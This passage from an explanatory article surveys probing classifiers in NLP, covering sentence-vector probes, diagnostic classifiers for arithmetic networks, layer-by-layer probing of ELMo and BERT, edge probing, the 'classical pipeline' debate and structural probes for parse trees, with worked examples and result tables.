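- which of two given words comes first, where guessing also gives 50%.

They tested an LSTM autoencoder, whose decoder learns to reproduce the original sentence, and plain averages of skip-gram embeddings. Both used vectors of 100 to 1,000 numbers. The 200,000 Wikipedia sentences in the tests were all in the encoders' training data. They chose these sentences to show the vectors at their best, so the scores may be lower on new text.

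The probe predicted the length range from the LSTM vectors with an accuracy of 82% to 87%. It also reached 45% to 65% with the averages, which surprised Adi and colleagues, because dividing by the number of words ought to remove the length. They first suspected that certain words are typical of long sentences. But when they replaced every word with a random one, accuracy fell only slightly. The better explanation is statistical. Suppose that the $n$ word vectors in a sentence are independent, with a mean of zero and an average squared length of $\sigma^2$. Then

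$$E\left\| \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i \right\|^2 = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

because the individual vectors partly cancel. An average of sixteen words is therefore typically about half as long as an average of four. Real word vectors only roughly meet these assumptions, but the measured averages did shrink as sentences grew longer.

Averaged word embeddings also gave 70% accuracy on predicting which of two words came first, although averaging discards word order. The probe received the embeddings of the two words as well as the sentence vector, and some words tend to come before others in English. When Adi and colleagues trained the probe on the two words alone, accuracy fell by only about three points. Without this comparison, the 70% would have looked like evidence that averages preserve word order. LSTM sentence vectors gave up to 91%, and removing them caused a large drop.

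Adi and colleagues then shuffled the words of every sentence and repeated the tests. The LSTM autoencoder's results barely changed, though it had only seen normal sentences in training. But its decoder's BLEU score, which measures how closely an output matches a reference text on a scale from 0 to 100, fell from 32.5 to 8.2. They concluded that the encoder had become a general memory for sequences of words, and that most of what the system had learned about English was in the decoder, which researchers discarded. Skip-thought vectors depended more on normal English, and shuffling reduced the accuracy of length prediction from 82.1% to 68.2%.

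BLEU was also a poor guide to what the vectors contained. When the LSTM's vectors grew from 750 to 1,000 numbers, its BLEU score rose, but the probe became worse at telling which words were in the sentence. Adi and colleagues suggested that a stronger decoder could predict more of the words on its own, so the encoder didn't have to store as much information about them.

### Ten probing tasks

By 2018 there were enough such studies to standardise, and Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018) did so in *What you can cram into a single \$&!#\*, vector*. They introduced the name "probing task" for a classification problem about a simple linguistic property of a sentence, and released ten such tasks with 100,000 training sentences each. They credited the general approach to Adi's group and to Shi, Padhi and Knight's 2016 study of translation networks, *Does String-Based Neural MT Learn Source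 Syntax?*

The tasks had stricter controls than earlier ones. The probe received only the sentence vector, so it could not use separate word embeddings as Adi's probe had. In the tasks about tense and number, the verb or noun that determined the answer never appeared in both training and test data. This prevented the kind of memorising possible in Köhn's study of word embeddings.

Conneau and colleagues trained each of three encoder designs in seven ways and also tested each with random weights. The table shows results for one design, an LSTM that reads the sentence in both directions and keeps the highest value of each unit across all the words. The probe was an MLP, and all figures are percentages.

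| What the probe predicts | Majority baseline | Averaged word embeddings | Encoder with random weights | Encoder trained on English–French translation | Estimated upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length (six ranges) | 20.0 | 66.6 | 73.3 | 80.1 | 100 |
| Which of 1,000 words occurs | 0.5 | 91.6 | 88.8 | 58.3 | 100 |
| Depth of the grammatical tree | 17.9 | 37.1 | 46.2 | 51.7 | 84.0 |
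| Sequence of main phrases | 5.0 | 68.1 | 71.8 | 81.9 | 84.0 |
| Whether two adjacent words are swapped | 50.0 | 50.8 | 70.6 | 73.7 | 98.0 |
| Tense of the main verb | 50.0 | 89.1 | 89.2 | 89.5 | 85.0 |
| Number of the subject | 50.0 | 82.1 | 85.8 | 90.3 | 88.0 |
| Number of the object | 50.0 | 79.8 | 81.9 | 89.1 | 86.5 |
| Whether a noun or verb has been replaced | 50.0 | 54.2 | 73.3 | 73.2 | 81.2 |
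| Whether two clauses are in reverse order | 50.0 | 54.8 | 68.3 | 75.4 | 85.0 |

Averaged embeddings do well on tense because English often repeats the same tense within a sentence. In 95.2% of the test sentences, the main verb's tense was also the most common one, so the probe did not have to find the main verb. The upper bound for this task is only a rough estimate. A parser assigned the labels automatically, and the bound is the share that one of the researchers judged correct in a sample of 200. A probe can exceed it by reproducing the parser's errors. Encoders trained to produce the same parser's trees scored above the bound on several tasks, and Conneau and colleagues dismissed most of these results as an artefact.

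The column for the encoder with random weights is the most surprising. This encoder had learned nothing about sentences, though it received good pretrained word embeddings as input. Its random recurrent weights still mixed the embeddings in a way that depended on word order, which raised the score for swapped words from 50.8% to 70.6%. Training on translation added only three more points there, but it added ten on the sequence of main phrases and seven on reversed clauses. A researcher who compared the trained encoder only with the majority baseline would have credited translation training with much larger gains. Kelly Zhang and Samuel Bowman also made random encoders a central baseline that year.

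The effect depended on the encoder's design. With random weights, a convolutional encoder, which combines neighbouring words in small windows, scored only 47.5% at identifying the sequence of main phrases. After training on translation, it scored 77.6%. Conneau and colleagues inferred that some designs are suited to representing sentences even before training.

They found the score for replaced words harder to explain. Knowing word positions should not help, because the replacement could be anywhere in the sentence. The figures are also hard to reconcile. About 52% of the sentences that people also judged contained a replacement, but the model with random weights labelled 83% of them as altered. Its accuracy on those sentences was therefore at most 69%, lower than the 73.3% reported for the whole test set. This makes the replaced-word result weak support for any claim about the encoder's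 design.

Training could also make a property harder to read. The probe identified which of 1,000 words was present 88.8% of the time when the encoder had random weights, 58.3% after training on translation and 17.5% after training as an autoencoder. An autoencoder must reproduce the words, so the information had to be there. Conneau and colleagues suggested that the vector stored it in a complex form that their MLP could not easily read. Adi's group had found autoencoders very good at preserving words, but they used the same name for a quite different test. Their probe received one word's embedding and only had to detect whether that word was present.

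Conneau and colleagues compared more than 40 sets of sentence vectors on the probing tasks and a collection of practical tasks. Vectors that did better at identifying words tended to do better on each practical task, while those that did better at predicting sentence length tended to do worse on most of them. Encoders trained to judge whether one sentence implies another did best on the practical tasks, but did worse than the translation encoders on most of the probing tasks. These results may mean that the practical tasks of the time required little more than knowing which words were in the sentence.

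### Two ways to do arithmetic

All of these studies probed the vector for a finished sentence. *Diagnostic Classifiers* (Veldhoen, Hupkes and Zuidema, 2016) used probes to work out what procedure a network follows while it reads. The networks read a made-up language of arithmetic, with the whole numbers from −10 to 10, plus, minus and brackets. The meaning of an expression is its answer, so it is clear what a network should represent at any point.

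The network was a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a relative of the LSTM, with 15 hidden units. It read one symbol at a time, and a weighted sum of its final hidden state gave the answer. It was trained on expressions with one, two, four, five and seven numbers. Its error rose only slowly with length, even for lengths absent from training, so it had apparently learned more than a list of answers.

The network could have learned at least two step-by-step procedures. The recursive strategy works out each bracket separately. It sets aside the result so far when a bracket opens, then combines it with the bracket's result when the bracket closes. The cumulative strategy (which Veldhoen and colleagues first called incremental) keeps one running total and adds or subtracts each number as it arrives. It needs a variable called the mode, which records whether to add or subtract the next number. A minus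 sign flips the mode. An opening bracket saves the current mode, and the matching closing bracket restores it.

The following table traces both strategies through (5 − ((2 − 3) + 7)), an example adapted from the longer version of the study, *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure* (Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema, 2017).

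| Symbol read | Recursive: current result | Cumulative: running total | Cumulative: mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| ( | 0 | 0 | + |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | + |
| − | 5 | 5 | − |
| ( | 0 | 5 | − |
| ( | 0 | 5 | − |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | − |
| − | 2 | 3 | + |
| 3 | −1 | 6 | + |
| ) | −1 | 6 | − |
| + | −1 | 6 | − |
| 7 | 6 | −1 | − |
| ) | −1 | −1 | − |
| ) | −1 | −1 | + |

Both strategies give the correct answer, −1, so the network's output cannot show which one it uses. But their intermediate values differ. After reading "3", a network that follows the recursive strategy should hold −1, the value of 2 − 3. Under the cumulative strategy it should hold 6, because subtracting (2 − 3) from 5 means subtracting 2 and adding 3.

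To compare them, the experimenters froze the network and recorded its hidden state after every symbol of many expressions. They trained one linear probe to predict the recursive result from the hidden state, another to predict the running total, and a third to predict the mode. They called these probes diagnostic classifiers. Linearity mattered because a more powerful probe might have done the arithmetic itself.

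Veldhoen and colleagues then tested the probes on 5,000 expressions with nine numbers. The predictions correlated at 0.95 with the running totals but only 0.52 with the recursive results. The probe for the mode was right at least 98% of the time on expressions with up to five numbers and 93% on those with nine. They concluded that the network followed something close to the cumulative strategy.

The two columns agree at five of the thirteen steps in the table, so a network that kept only a running total would still show some correlation with the recursive results. The 0.52 therefore does not mean that the network partly follows the recursive strategy. It doesn't entirely rule out that strategy either. The network could store the recursive results in a form that a linear probe cannot read, so the evidence against the recursive strategy is weaker than the evidence for the running total.

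Even the running total was only an approximate fit. The symbolic total stays the same until the next number arrives, while the probe's prediction changed a little at every symbol. The probes also did poorly on right-branching expressions, such as (5 − (2 − (3 − 7))), where all the brackets close at the end. In 2016 the group explained this by the number of saved modes that the network would have to store. In the longer version they argued instead that storing the modes should not be a problem, because no numbers follow the closing brackets and the cumulative strategy therefore never uses the saved modes. They did not explain why the probes did poorly on these expressions.

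Hupkes and colleagues had first looked at plots of the individual units. Two of the 15 changed sharply when the mode changed, but the plots did not show whether the network computed the mode there. A probe can combine all the units and be scored on thousands of examples. Hupkes and colleagues expected the method to work on larger networks trained on real language. Mario Giulianelli and colleagues soon applied it to subject–verb agreement in *Under the Hood* (2018). The first BlackboxNLP workshop on analysing neural networks was held the same year.

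### Comparing the layers of a network

A recurrent network can have several layers, and a probe can be trained on the hidden states of each. Shi and colleagues did this for the encoders of translation networks. One probe, a logistic regression, predicted properties of the whole sentence, such as the tense of its main verb and the sequence of its main phrases. They sorted these sequences into the 19 most common patterns and a category for the rest. They also extracted complete parse trees from the encoders, and concluded that the encoders had learned much of English syntax as a by-product of learning to translate. Lower layers were better for predicting local properties such as part of speech, and higher layers for properties of the whole sentence. Conneau's group later pointed out that the training sets for these probes were small, and that Shi and colleagues might not have prevented the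 same verbs from appearing in both training and test data.

Belinkov and colleagues studied morphology, the structure of words. They trained translation networks with two-layer LSTMs on transcripts of TED talks, in several language pairs. They froze each network and trained an MLP to predict the part of speech or the full grammatical label of each word from its vector. Full labels are hard to predict in Arabic, which had 1,969 of them in this dataset.

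The largest differences came from how words were represented in the network's input. When the Arabic–English network learned one embedding for each word, the probe identified parts of speech with 80.3% accuracy. When the network instead built each word's vector from its letters, accuracy rose to 93.7%, and BLEU rose from 24.7 to 28.4. In another Arabic network, accuracy on words absent from the training data rose by 37.6 points. Arabic writes "the" as a prefix and marks many plurals with a suffix, so the spelling of an unfamiliar word often indicates its part of speech.

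The first layer was better than the original word vectors for predicting word structure, presumably because it added context. It was also better than the second layer in every language Belinkov and colleagues tried. Yet two-layer networks translated better than one-layer networks. They inferred from these results that lower layers represent the structure of words, while higher layers represent more about meaning. The claim about lower layers follows from their probes, but the claim about higher layers was a guess, because none of the probes in this study predicted meaning.

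They also varied the language that an Arabic encoder learned to translate into, while keeping the Arabic sentences the same. The probe did best when the network translated into English, then German, and worst for Hebrew, although they had expected Hebrew's similarly rich morphology to make the encoder learn more about Arabic word structure. Translation into English was also the most accurate, so those networks may simply have learned more. But an autoencoder that reproduced Arabic sentences almost perfectly gave worse probing results than the translation networks, so a high BLEU score did not guarantee good probing results. *Encodings of Source Syntax* (2020) still described the evidence on how the target language affects an encoder as mixed.

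*From phonemes to images* (2016), by Lieke Gelderloos and Grzegorz Chrupała, found a similar division between layers in a network that was trained on a different task, so the pattern did not depend on translation. The network, a stack of GRU layers, learned to predict the visual features of an image from its description, which was written as a sequence of speech sounds with no spaces between words. The lower layers were more sensitive to the form of short stretches of sound, and the top layer was more sensitive to the parts of the meaning that were visible in the picture.

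Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio came to the method from image recognition. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), they attached a separate linear classifier to each layer of an image network. Their probes predicted the categories that the network was learning to assign, whereas the language researchers had chosen properties that their networks were never trained to output. They found that the categories became steadily easier to separate linearly with each layer. A layer can make information easier to read without adding any, so this result is consistent with the data processing inequality. Alain and Bengio attributed the trend to training, which requires the categories to be linearly separable only at the last layer. They also used the probes to find problems that a network's overall error did not reveal.

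Researchers now do the same with large language models. *LPASS* (2025), a paper on finding security flaws in computer code, describes the usual setup as one linear probe after each layer, trained to predict a simple property such as the number of lines in the code.

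## What did layer-by-layer probing find in transformers?

The translation networks that Belinkov and colleagues probed in 2017 had only two layers to compare. Deeper language models followed in 2018, and engineers began to train a model once to predict words in a large amount of plain text, then reuse its activations for other tasks as contextual word vectors (one for each occurrence of a word). One popular model, ELMo, combines two LSTM language models, one that reads forwards and predicts the next word and one that reads backwards and predicts the previous word. At each layer, a word's vector is the two models' hidden states joined end to end.

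Peters, Neumann and colleagues (2018), in *Dissecting Contextual Word Embeddings*, tested whether the design of such a model affects what it learns. They compared two- and four-layer LSTMs with a six-layer transformer and a sixteen-layer convolutional network. All four predicted words in both directions, learned from the same news text, and built each word's first vector, at layer 0, from its letters alone.

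A linear probe for part of speech reached an accuracy of 97.2% to 97.4% across the network designs. The best layer was the first in the LSTM, the second in the transformer and the third in the convolutional network. Another linear probe combined the vectors of the first and last words of a stretch of text and predicted what kind of phrase it was, if any. Its F1 score, which falls if a probe misses real phrases or reports false ones, was close to 80% for the best layers, compared with 18.1% for GloVe embeddings. These layers were at or above the best layers for part of speech.

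The third test was coreference, where two expressions refer to the same thing. In 904 sentences with a pronoun, Peters and colleagues looked at the earlier nouns that matched the pronoun in grammatical number. They chose the one whose vector was most similar to the pronoun's, after removing what the pronoun's vector shared with its neighbours. This picked the right noun 52% to 57% of the time at the best layers, which were near the top of each network. Always choosing the first noun that matched in number was right 47% of the time, and a dedicated coreference system was right 64% of the time.

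All three designs thus showed the same order, from part of speech to phrases to coreference. However, the coreference test used the similarity of whole vectors instead of a trained probe, and this similarity had often failed to reflect gender in Yaghoobzadeh and Schütze's artificial language. A trained probe might have found coreference in lower layers.

Peters and colleagues also described layer 0 as containing only word structure, because it did well on analogies of form, such as "bird" to "birds", but badly on analogies of meaning, such as "Athens" to "Greece". This description fits the four-layer LSTM, which scored 74.2% on form and 11.5% on meaning. But the transformer scored 48.8% on meaning, so its layer 0 must have contained a fair amount of information about meaning too.

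### Edge probing

BERT gave researchers many more layers to compare, 12 in BERT-base and 24 in BERT-large, and anyone could run the same tasks on every layer. When two models get different probing scores, the cause may be their training text, their design or the length of their vectors. Layers within one BERT model share all three, so a difference between their scores is better evidence of the effect of depth.

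Tenney, Xia and colleagues (2019), in *What do you learn from context?*, introduced edge probing, a common task format for comparing many linguistic properties. An "edge" is a labelled link between two stretches of a sentence. In "Mary pushed John", for example, the probe receives the vectors for "pushed" and "Mary" and must predict that Mary is doing the pushing. It receives no other word's vector, so it can use information about the rest of the sentence only if the model has encoded it in those two vectors. Some tasks, such as part of speech, use only one stretch. The probe averages the vectors in each stretch with learned weights and passes the result to an MLP.

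They tested CoVe (an LSTM trained on translation), ELMo, OpenAI's first GPT and BERT on eight kinds of task. The table gives F1 scores for most of the datasets. The "embeddings only" column uses BERT-large's layer 0, before the model has added any context. In the last two columns, the probe could use a weighted mix of all layers.

| Task | What the probe predicts | BERT-large, embeddings only | BERT-large | ELMo |
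|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | noun, verb and so on | 88.1 | 96.9 | 96.7 |
| Constituents | type of phrase | 69.0 | 87.0 | 84.6 |
| Dependencies | grammatical relation of a word to its head | 80.2 | 95.4 | 93.9 |
| Entities | person, organisation, place and so on | 91.8 | 96.5 | 95.6 |
| Semantic roles | who did what to whom | 76.5 | 92.3 | 90.1 |
| Proto-roles | finer properties, such as whether the pusher was aware of pushing | 79.6 | 85.8 | 84.8 |
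| Coreference | whether two expressions refer to the same thing | 75.7 | 91.4 | 84.0 |
| Hard coreference (Winograd) | the same, where grammar alone doesn't settle it | 53.0 | 61.4 | 53.5 |
| Relations | for example, that one thing caused another | 56.2 | 82.4 | 77.8 |

Context helped most with grammar and less with meaning, even within the single task of labeling semantic roles. ELMo's contextual layers added 19.0 points for the core roles, which are closely tied to grammar, but only 8.8 points for others, such as purpose and cause. Relations appear to be an exception largely because individual words can reveal the answer. For example, "caused" anywhere in a sentence strongly suggests that one thing caused another. A probe given word vectors and an unordered list of the sentence's words closed more than 70% of the gap to ELMo on this task. The score of 61.4 for hard coreference is misleading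 because individual runs scored either in the mid-50s or the high 60s.

Much of the contextual information came from neighbouring words. A baseline that combined ELMo's word vectors with one word of context on either side closed 72% of the average gap between those word vectors and the full model. With two words on either side, it closed 79% and equalled ELMo at identifying types of phrase. A good score on phrases therefore doesn't show that a model represents the structure of a whole sentence. Dependencies provided better evidence, because ELMo's score fell by only seven points as the distance between a word and its head grew from zero to eight words, while the baselines' scores fell rapidly.

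The experiment also gave a first indication of where in BERT the information was. When the probe used only the embeddings and the top layer, BERT-large scored 84.2 on average, slightly below BERT-base's 84.8. When the probe used a mix of all layers, BERT-large scored 87.3 and BERT-base 86.3. The larger model's top layer had evidently lost information that was available in lower layers, or made it harder to read.

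### Which layers are most useful for other tasks?

Liu, Gardner and colleagues (2019), in *Linguistic Knowledge and Transferability of Contextual Representations*, trained a separate linear probe on each layer of six models: ELMo with two LSTM layers, ELMo with four, a transformer version of ELMo, GPT, BERT-base and BERT-large. By their count, the probes covered seventeen tasks. One of the less common tasks was judging whether an event took place. For example, "Jo didn't remember to leave" implies Jo stayed, while "Jo didn't remember leaving" implies Jo left.

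They could compare ten of the results with the best published systems that had no pretraining. With only a linear probe, the best layer of BERT-large averaged 85.1, compared with 83.4 for those systems and 59.9 for GloVe. The differences on some individual tasks were much larger. BERT-large beat the earlier system by about 12 points at identifying the role a preposition expresses, but trailed by seven at recognising names.

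To test whether low scores reflected missing information or the limits of a linear probe, Liu and colleagues tried two larger probes on ELMo's vectors. An MLP saw one word at a time, while a small LSTM read the vectors of the whole sentence before a linear classifier made the prediction. At finding grammatical errors, the linear probe scored 29.4, the MLP 47.5 and the LSTM 48.9. Seeing other words added very little, so the individual vectors apparently contained most of the information that the linear probe missed, in a nonlinear form. At naming the phrase three levels above a word in the parse tree, the scores were 67.5, 78.8 and 85.0. Here the LSTM gained information from the other words that the word's own vector did not provide. The comparison does not show how much of the MLP's improvement came from learning the task itself, a problem that later work on selectivity addressed.

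In the LSTMs, the first layer was consistently the most useful across tasks, while the best layer in the transformers varied by task and was usually near the middle. A weighted mix of layers beat the best single layer on most tasks in the transformers, but the first layer beat the mix on most tasks in the LSTMs.

Liu and colleagues explained this as a trade-off between general information and information specific to the model's own training task. To test this, they used word prediction as a probing task on the three ELMo models, keeping each layer's vectors fixed and retraining only the final step that predicts the neighbouring words. In the LSTMs, prediction generally improved from layer to layer, though the first two layers of the deeper model were nearly equal. In the transformer, the top layer predicted best, but performance rose and fell across the middle layers. Layers that were better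 at word prediction tended to be worse at the linguistic tasks.

The geometry of the vectors fits this account. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) found that a word's vectors are much less similar across sentences in the upper layers of ELMo, BERT and GPT-2 than in the lower layers, so the upper layers depend more on context. At every layer, a single fixed vector could explain on average less than 5% of the variation in a word's vectors.

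A good coreference score near the top of a network thus has two possible explanations. Peters and colleagues saw a hierarchy in which the upper layers represent longer-range meaning. Liu and colleagues thought it more likely that the upper layers serve word prediction and contain some semantic information because it happens to help. Probing scores can't show which explanation is right, because a probe would find the information in either case.

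Some results seem to conflict because the experiments differed. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, GPT averaged 75.0 and ELMo 81.6, but both averaged 84.4 with edge probing. Liu and colleagues noted that GPT sees only the words to the left and received only lower-case text, which makes names harder to spot. Edge probing used different tasks and gave the probe whole phrases and a mix of layers.

Results for random weights disagreed in a similar way. In Liu's study, the first LSTM layer of an untrained ELMo averaged 39.3, well below the 52.1 of its layer 0. In the edge-probing study, an ELMo with a trained layer 0 and random weights above it did better than word vectors alone, but the probe could read layer 0 directly. Learned weights above layer 0 accounted for over 70% of the full ELMo's improvement over the word vectors, and the network's design for the rest.

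### The pipeline claim

Engineers had long built language software as a pipeline. One program labelled the parts of speech, the next parsed the sentence, and later ones found names, semantic roles and coreference, each using the output of earlier programs. In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) tested whether BERT's layers follow the same order. They located each of the edge-probing tasks in the network in two ways.

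The first method looks at which layers a probe relies on when it can use all of them. The probe receives a mixture of the vectors for word $i$ at every layer,

$$h_i = \gamma \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} s^{(\ell)} h_i^{(\ell)}, \qquad s^{(\ell)} = \frac{e^{a^{(\ell)}}}{\sum_{k=0}^{L} e^{a^{(k)}}}$$

where $L$ is the number of layers and $\gamma$ scales the whole mixture. Training adjusts the numbers $a^{(\ell)}$ along with the probe. The second formula, the softmax function, turns them into weights that are positive and add up to one. Tenney and colleagues summarised the weights for each task by their centre of gravity,

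$$\bar{E}_s = \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} \ell \, s^{(\ell)}$$

which is the average layer, counting each layer by its weight. This is only a rough guide to where the information is. If one layer's vectors are twice as long as another's, for instance, it can contribute as much to the mixture with half the weight.

The second method measures how many layers the probe needs. They trained a series of probes, $P^{(0)}, P^{(1)}, \dots, P^{(L)}$, where $P^{(\ell)}$ can use layer $\ell$ and all the layers below it. The gain from adding layer $\ell$ is

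$$\Delta^{(\ell)} = \text{Score}(P^{(\ell)}) - \text{Score}(P^{(\ell-1)})$$

and the expected layer is the average of the layers weighted by these gains:

$$\bar{E}_\Delta = \frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \ell \, \Delta^{(\ell)}}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \Delta^{(\ell)}}$$

The probes are cumulative because the information may be spread over several layers, and upper layers may discard some of it. The formula excludes examples that $P^{(0)}$ already gets right from the embeddings and those that the full model still gets wrong.

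Here is an invented example for a network with four layers above the embeddings:

| Layer | Part of speech: weight | Part of speech: cumulative F1 | Coreference: weight | Coreference: cumulative F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 88 | 0.1 | 70 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 94 | 0.1 | 78 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 96 | 0.2 | 82 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 97 | 0.3 | 88 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 97 | 0.3 | 90 |

For part of speech, the centre of gravity is $1(0.4) + 2(0.3) + 3(0.1) + 4(0.1) = 1.7$. The gains are 6, 2, 1 and 0, so the expected layer is $(6 + 4 + 3 + 0)/9 \approx 1.4$. For coreference, the centre of gravity is 2.6, and gains of 8, 4, 6 and 2 give an expected layer of $(8 + 8 + 18 + 8)/20 = 2.1$. Coreference comes later on both measures. But its largest gain is at layer 1, so an expected layer of 2.1 does not mean that the network handles coreference at layer 2.

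In BERT-large, part of speech came first by both measures, followed by constituents, dependencies, semantic roles and coreference. BERT-base showed the same general order, with each task at about the same relative height. The other three tasks don't have a clear place in this pipeline. For relations and proto-roles, the weights were close to uniform and the scores improved gradually over nearly all the layers. For entities, many examples needed only layer 1, but the weights leaned slightly towards the upper layers. The paper's abstract nevertheless places entities between parsing and semantic roles.

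The two measures also placed the tasks at different layers. For many tasks, the gains were largest in layers 1 to 7 of BERT-large, while the weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues attributed the early gains to shortcuts that solve the easy examples. The highest weights tended to fall on or just after the last layers that still improved the score, so they may better reflect the hard examples. The evidence for an order among tasks is therefore much stronger than the evidence for assigning a task to a particular layer.

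### Objections to the pipeline

Tenney and colleagues themselves pointed out that the order holds only on average. In a sentence beginning "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", probes on BERT-base's lower layers labelled "toronto" as a place. At higher layers, the probes identified its semantic role as the thing being "smoked" (beaten), and then the entity label changed to an organisation, the sports team. In another sentence, the probes first treated "today" in "china today" as an ordinary noun and a date, and later as part of the name of a television network. In a strict pipeline, each step finishes before the next one starts, so a semantic role could not change an earlier decision.

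These examples show that the order can vary, but not how often it does. Tenney and colleagues looked for ambiguous sentences, since 89% of part-of-speech labels were already correct at layer 0. The order of the label changes also doesn't prove that the role caused the new entity label. Separate probes produced the labels at each layer, and nobody altered the representation of the role to see whether the entity label would change.

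The expected layer also depends on which examples are in the dataset. Suppose, for illustration, that a network relates neighbouring words at layer 2 and distant words at layer 10, whatever the task. If 80% of the dependency examples involve neighbouring words, their expected layer is $0.8 \times 2 + 0.2 \times 10 = 3.6$. If only 30% of the coreference examples do, their expected layer is $0.3 \times 2 + 0.7 \times 10 = 7.6$. Coreference would seem to come much later, even though the network treats the two tasks alike at any given distance. The edge-probing study did find that most of the contextual information for the syntactic tasks was local, while coreference depended more on distant words. Part of the published order could therefore reflect distance rather than the kind of linguistic property.

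The order does seem to hold roughly for other versions of BERT. *What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) probed a Dutch model and a multilingual one with four tasks and found approximately the same progression in both. The most informative layers came consistently earlier in the multilingual model. However, a closer analysis of part-of-speech tagging gave evidence against a neatly ordered pipeline.

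Niu, Lu and Penn (2022), in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, re-examined Tenney's probes and an earlier study by Ganesh Jawahar and colleagues, which had assigned surface properties to BERT's lower layers, grammar to the middle and meaning to the top. They concluded that this separation "lacks conclusive empirical support". Their own probe, GridLoc, takes account of a word's position in the sentence, the stage of the probe's training and the random seed, as well as the layer. It detected stronger regularities than those based on layers. Niu and colleagues still think that BERT's structure reflects linguistic properties, but doubt that depth is the best way to explain it. Their criticism undermines the popular picture of three bands of layers more than the weaker claim that, averaged over standard datasets, probes can read parts of speech from earlier layers than coreference.

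### Parse trees in the vector space

The probes described so far predicted one label at a time. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, tested whether a sentence's word vectors represent its whole parse tree. In a dependency tree, every word except the root is attached to a head, and the distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them. Hewitt's companion article, *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, uses the sentence "The chef who ran to the store was out of food". It contains the words "the store was out of food", but the chef is the one who has run out. In the tree, "was" is one link from "chef" and four from "store".

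If the distances between all pairs of words are known, so is the tree, because words at distance 1 are linked. Hewitt and Manning therefore looked for these distances in the geometry of the vectors. Since a vector has to contain much besides grammar, they allowed a linear map $B$ to select and stretch the relevant directions first. The squared distance between two words after this map is

$$d_B(h_i, h_j)^2 = \big(B(h_i - h_j)\big)^\top \big(B(h_i - h_j)\big)$$

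and training chooses the $B$ that minimises

$$\sum_{s} \frac{1}{|s|^2} \sum_{i,j} \left| d_T(w_i, w_j) - d_B(h_i, h_j)^2 \right|$$

where $d_T$ is the distance in the tree and $|s|$ is the number of words in sentence $s$. The same $B$ has to work for every sentence.

Take the phrase "eat fresh fish". "Eat" and "fresh" are both linked to "fish", so the tree distances are 1 for eat–fish, 1 for fresh–fish and 2 for eat–fresh. Suppose a network gives the words these invented vectors:

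- eat: (1, 0, 0)
- fresh: (0, 1, 0)
- fish: (0, 0, 3)

The squared distances between the raw vectors are 10 for eat–fish, 10 for fresh–fish and 2 for eat–fresh. The two words that have no link in the tree are the closest together. Now let

$$B = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

which drops the third number. The words move to (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0), and the squared distances become 1, 1 and 2, exactly as in the tree. The phrase's contribution to the quantity that training minimises falls from 4 to 0.

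The example also shows why squaring is useful. The links from "fish" to "eat" and "fresh" are at right angles, so by Pythagoras's theorem their squared lengths add up along the path. With enough dimensions, any tree can be fitted exactly by giving each link its own perpendicular direction. Ordinary distances cannot fit every tree. If three words all hang from a fourth, each must be at distance 1 from the fourth and distance 2 from the other two. Every pair would then have to lie on opposite sides of the fourth word, which is impossible for three words. Hewitt and Manning say they used squared distances because these consistently worked better in practice.

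To score the probe, they join the words of each test sentence into the tree with the smallest total predicted distance, called the minimum spanning tree. They then calculate the percentage of its links that are in the correct tree, ignoring direction. In the example, the probe gets both links right, while linking each word to the next would get only one right. To recover the direction, they train a second linear map so that the squared length of a word's mapped vector predicts the word's depth, the number of links between it and the root. The deeper of two linked words is then the dependent.

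| Representation | Correct links | Correlation with tree distances | Root identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each word linked to the next | 48.9% | 0.58 | 2.9% |
| ELMo layer 0, without context | 26.8% | 0.44 | 54.3% |
| ELMo layer 0, averaged with nearby words | 51.7% | 0.61 | 54.3% |
| ELMo layer 0 followed by a random LSTM | 59.8% | 0.73 | 64.4% |
| ELMo layer 1 | 77.0% | 0.83 | 86.5% |
| BERT-base layer 7 | 79.8% | 0.85 | 88.0% |
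| BERT-large layer 15 | 82.5% | 0.86 | 89.4% |

Almost half the links in English join neighbouring words, so a baseline that simply links neighbours scores 48.9%. A random LSTM scores 11 points higher because it mixes information from nearby words. Training adds another 17 points in ELMo and more in BERT. The best layers of BERT are again near the middle or somewhat above it. Accuracy stopped improving once $B$ had 64 or 128 output dimensions, so the map needs only a small part of the 768- or 1,024-dimensional space.

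*A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* questioned the method by comparing the structural probe with a more traditional parser that had the same small number of adjustable weights. The parser got more links right in seven of nine languages, including English, where it led by 11.1 percentage points. The structural probe did better on a second measure, but the paper found no clear reason to prefer that measure. Hewitt and Manning had expected that a large neural network could extract better trees, but this parser was no larger than their probe. The result suggests that BERT's vectors contain more readable information about grammar than the structural probe recovers. It does not refute the narrower claim about distances, which the parser was not designed to test.

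Someya, Yoshida and colleagues (2025), in *Derivational Probing*, have since combined the structural probe with Tenney's expected layer. They asked whether BERT builds the small phrases of a sentence before its overall frame, the main verb and the words directly attached to it. They trained cumulative structural probes on 40,000 single-clause Wikipedia sentences and calculated a separate expected layer for each part of the tree. Phrases such as the subject and object had lower expected layers than the frame in both sizes of BERT and all four sentence patterns they studied. This is more convincing than an order among separate tasks, because all the parts come from the same sentences and use the same score. The phrases may still have an advantage if their words are closer together.

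Someya and colleagues also examined sentences such as "The senators behind the brilliant architect avoid spicy dishes", where a singular noun comes between the plural subject and its verb. BERT-base preferred the correct verb form in 984 of 1,000 cases and BERT-large in 983. The frame's expected layer differed between successes and failures, so they concluded that the timing matters for agreement. But BERT-base failed only 16 times and BERT-large 17, and the difference in timing may not have caused those failures.

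### What holds for current models?

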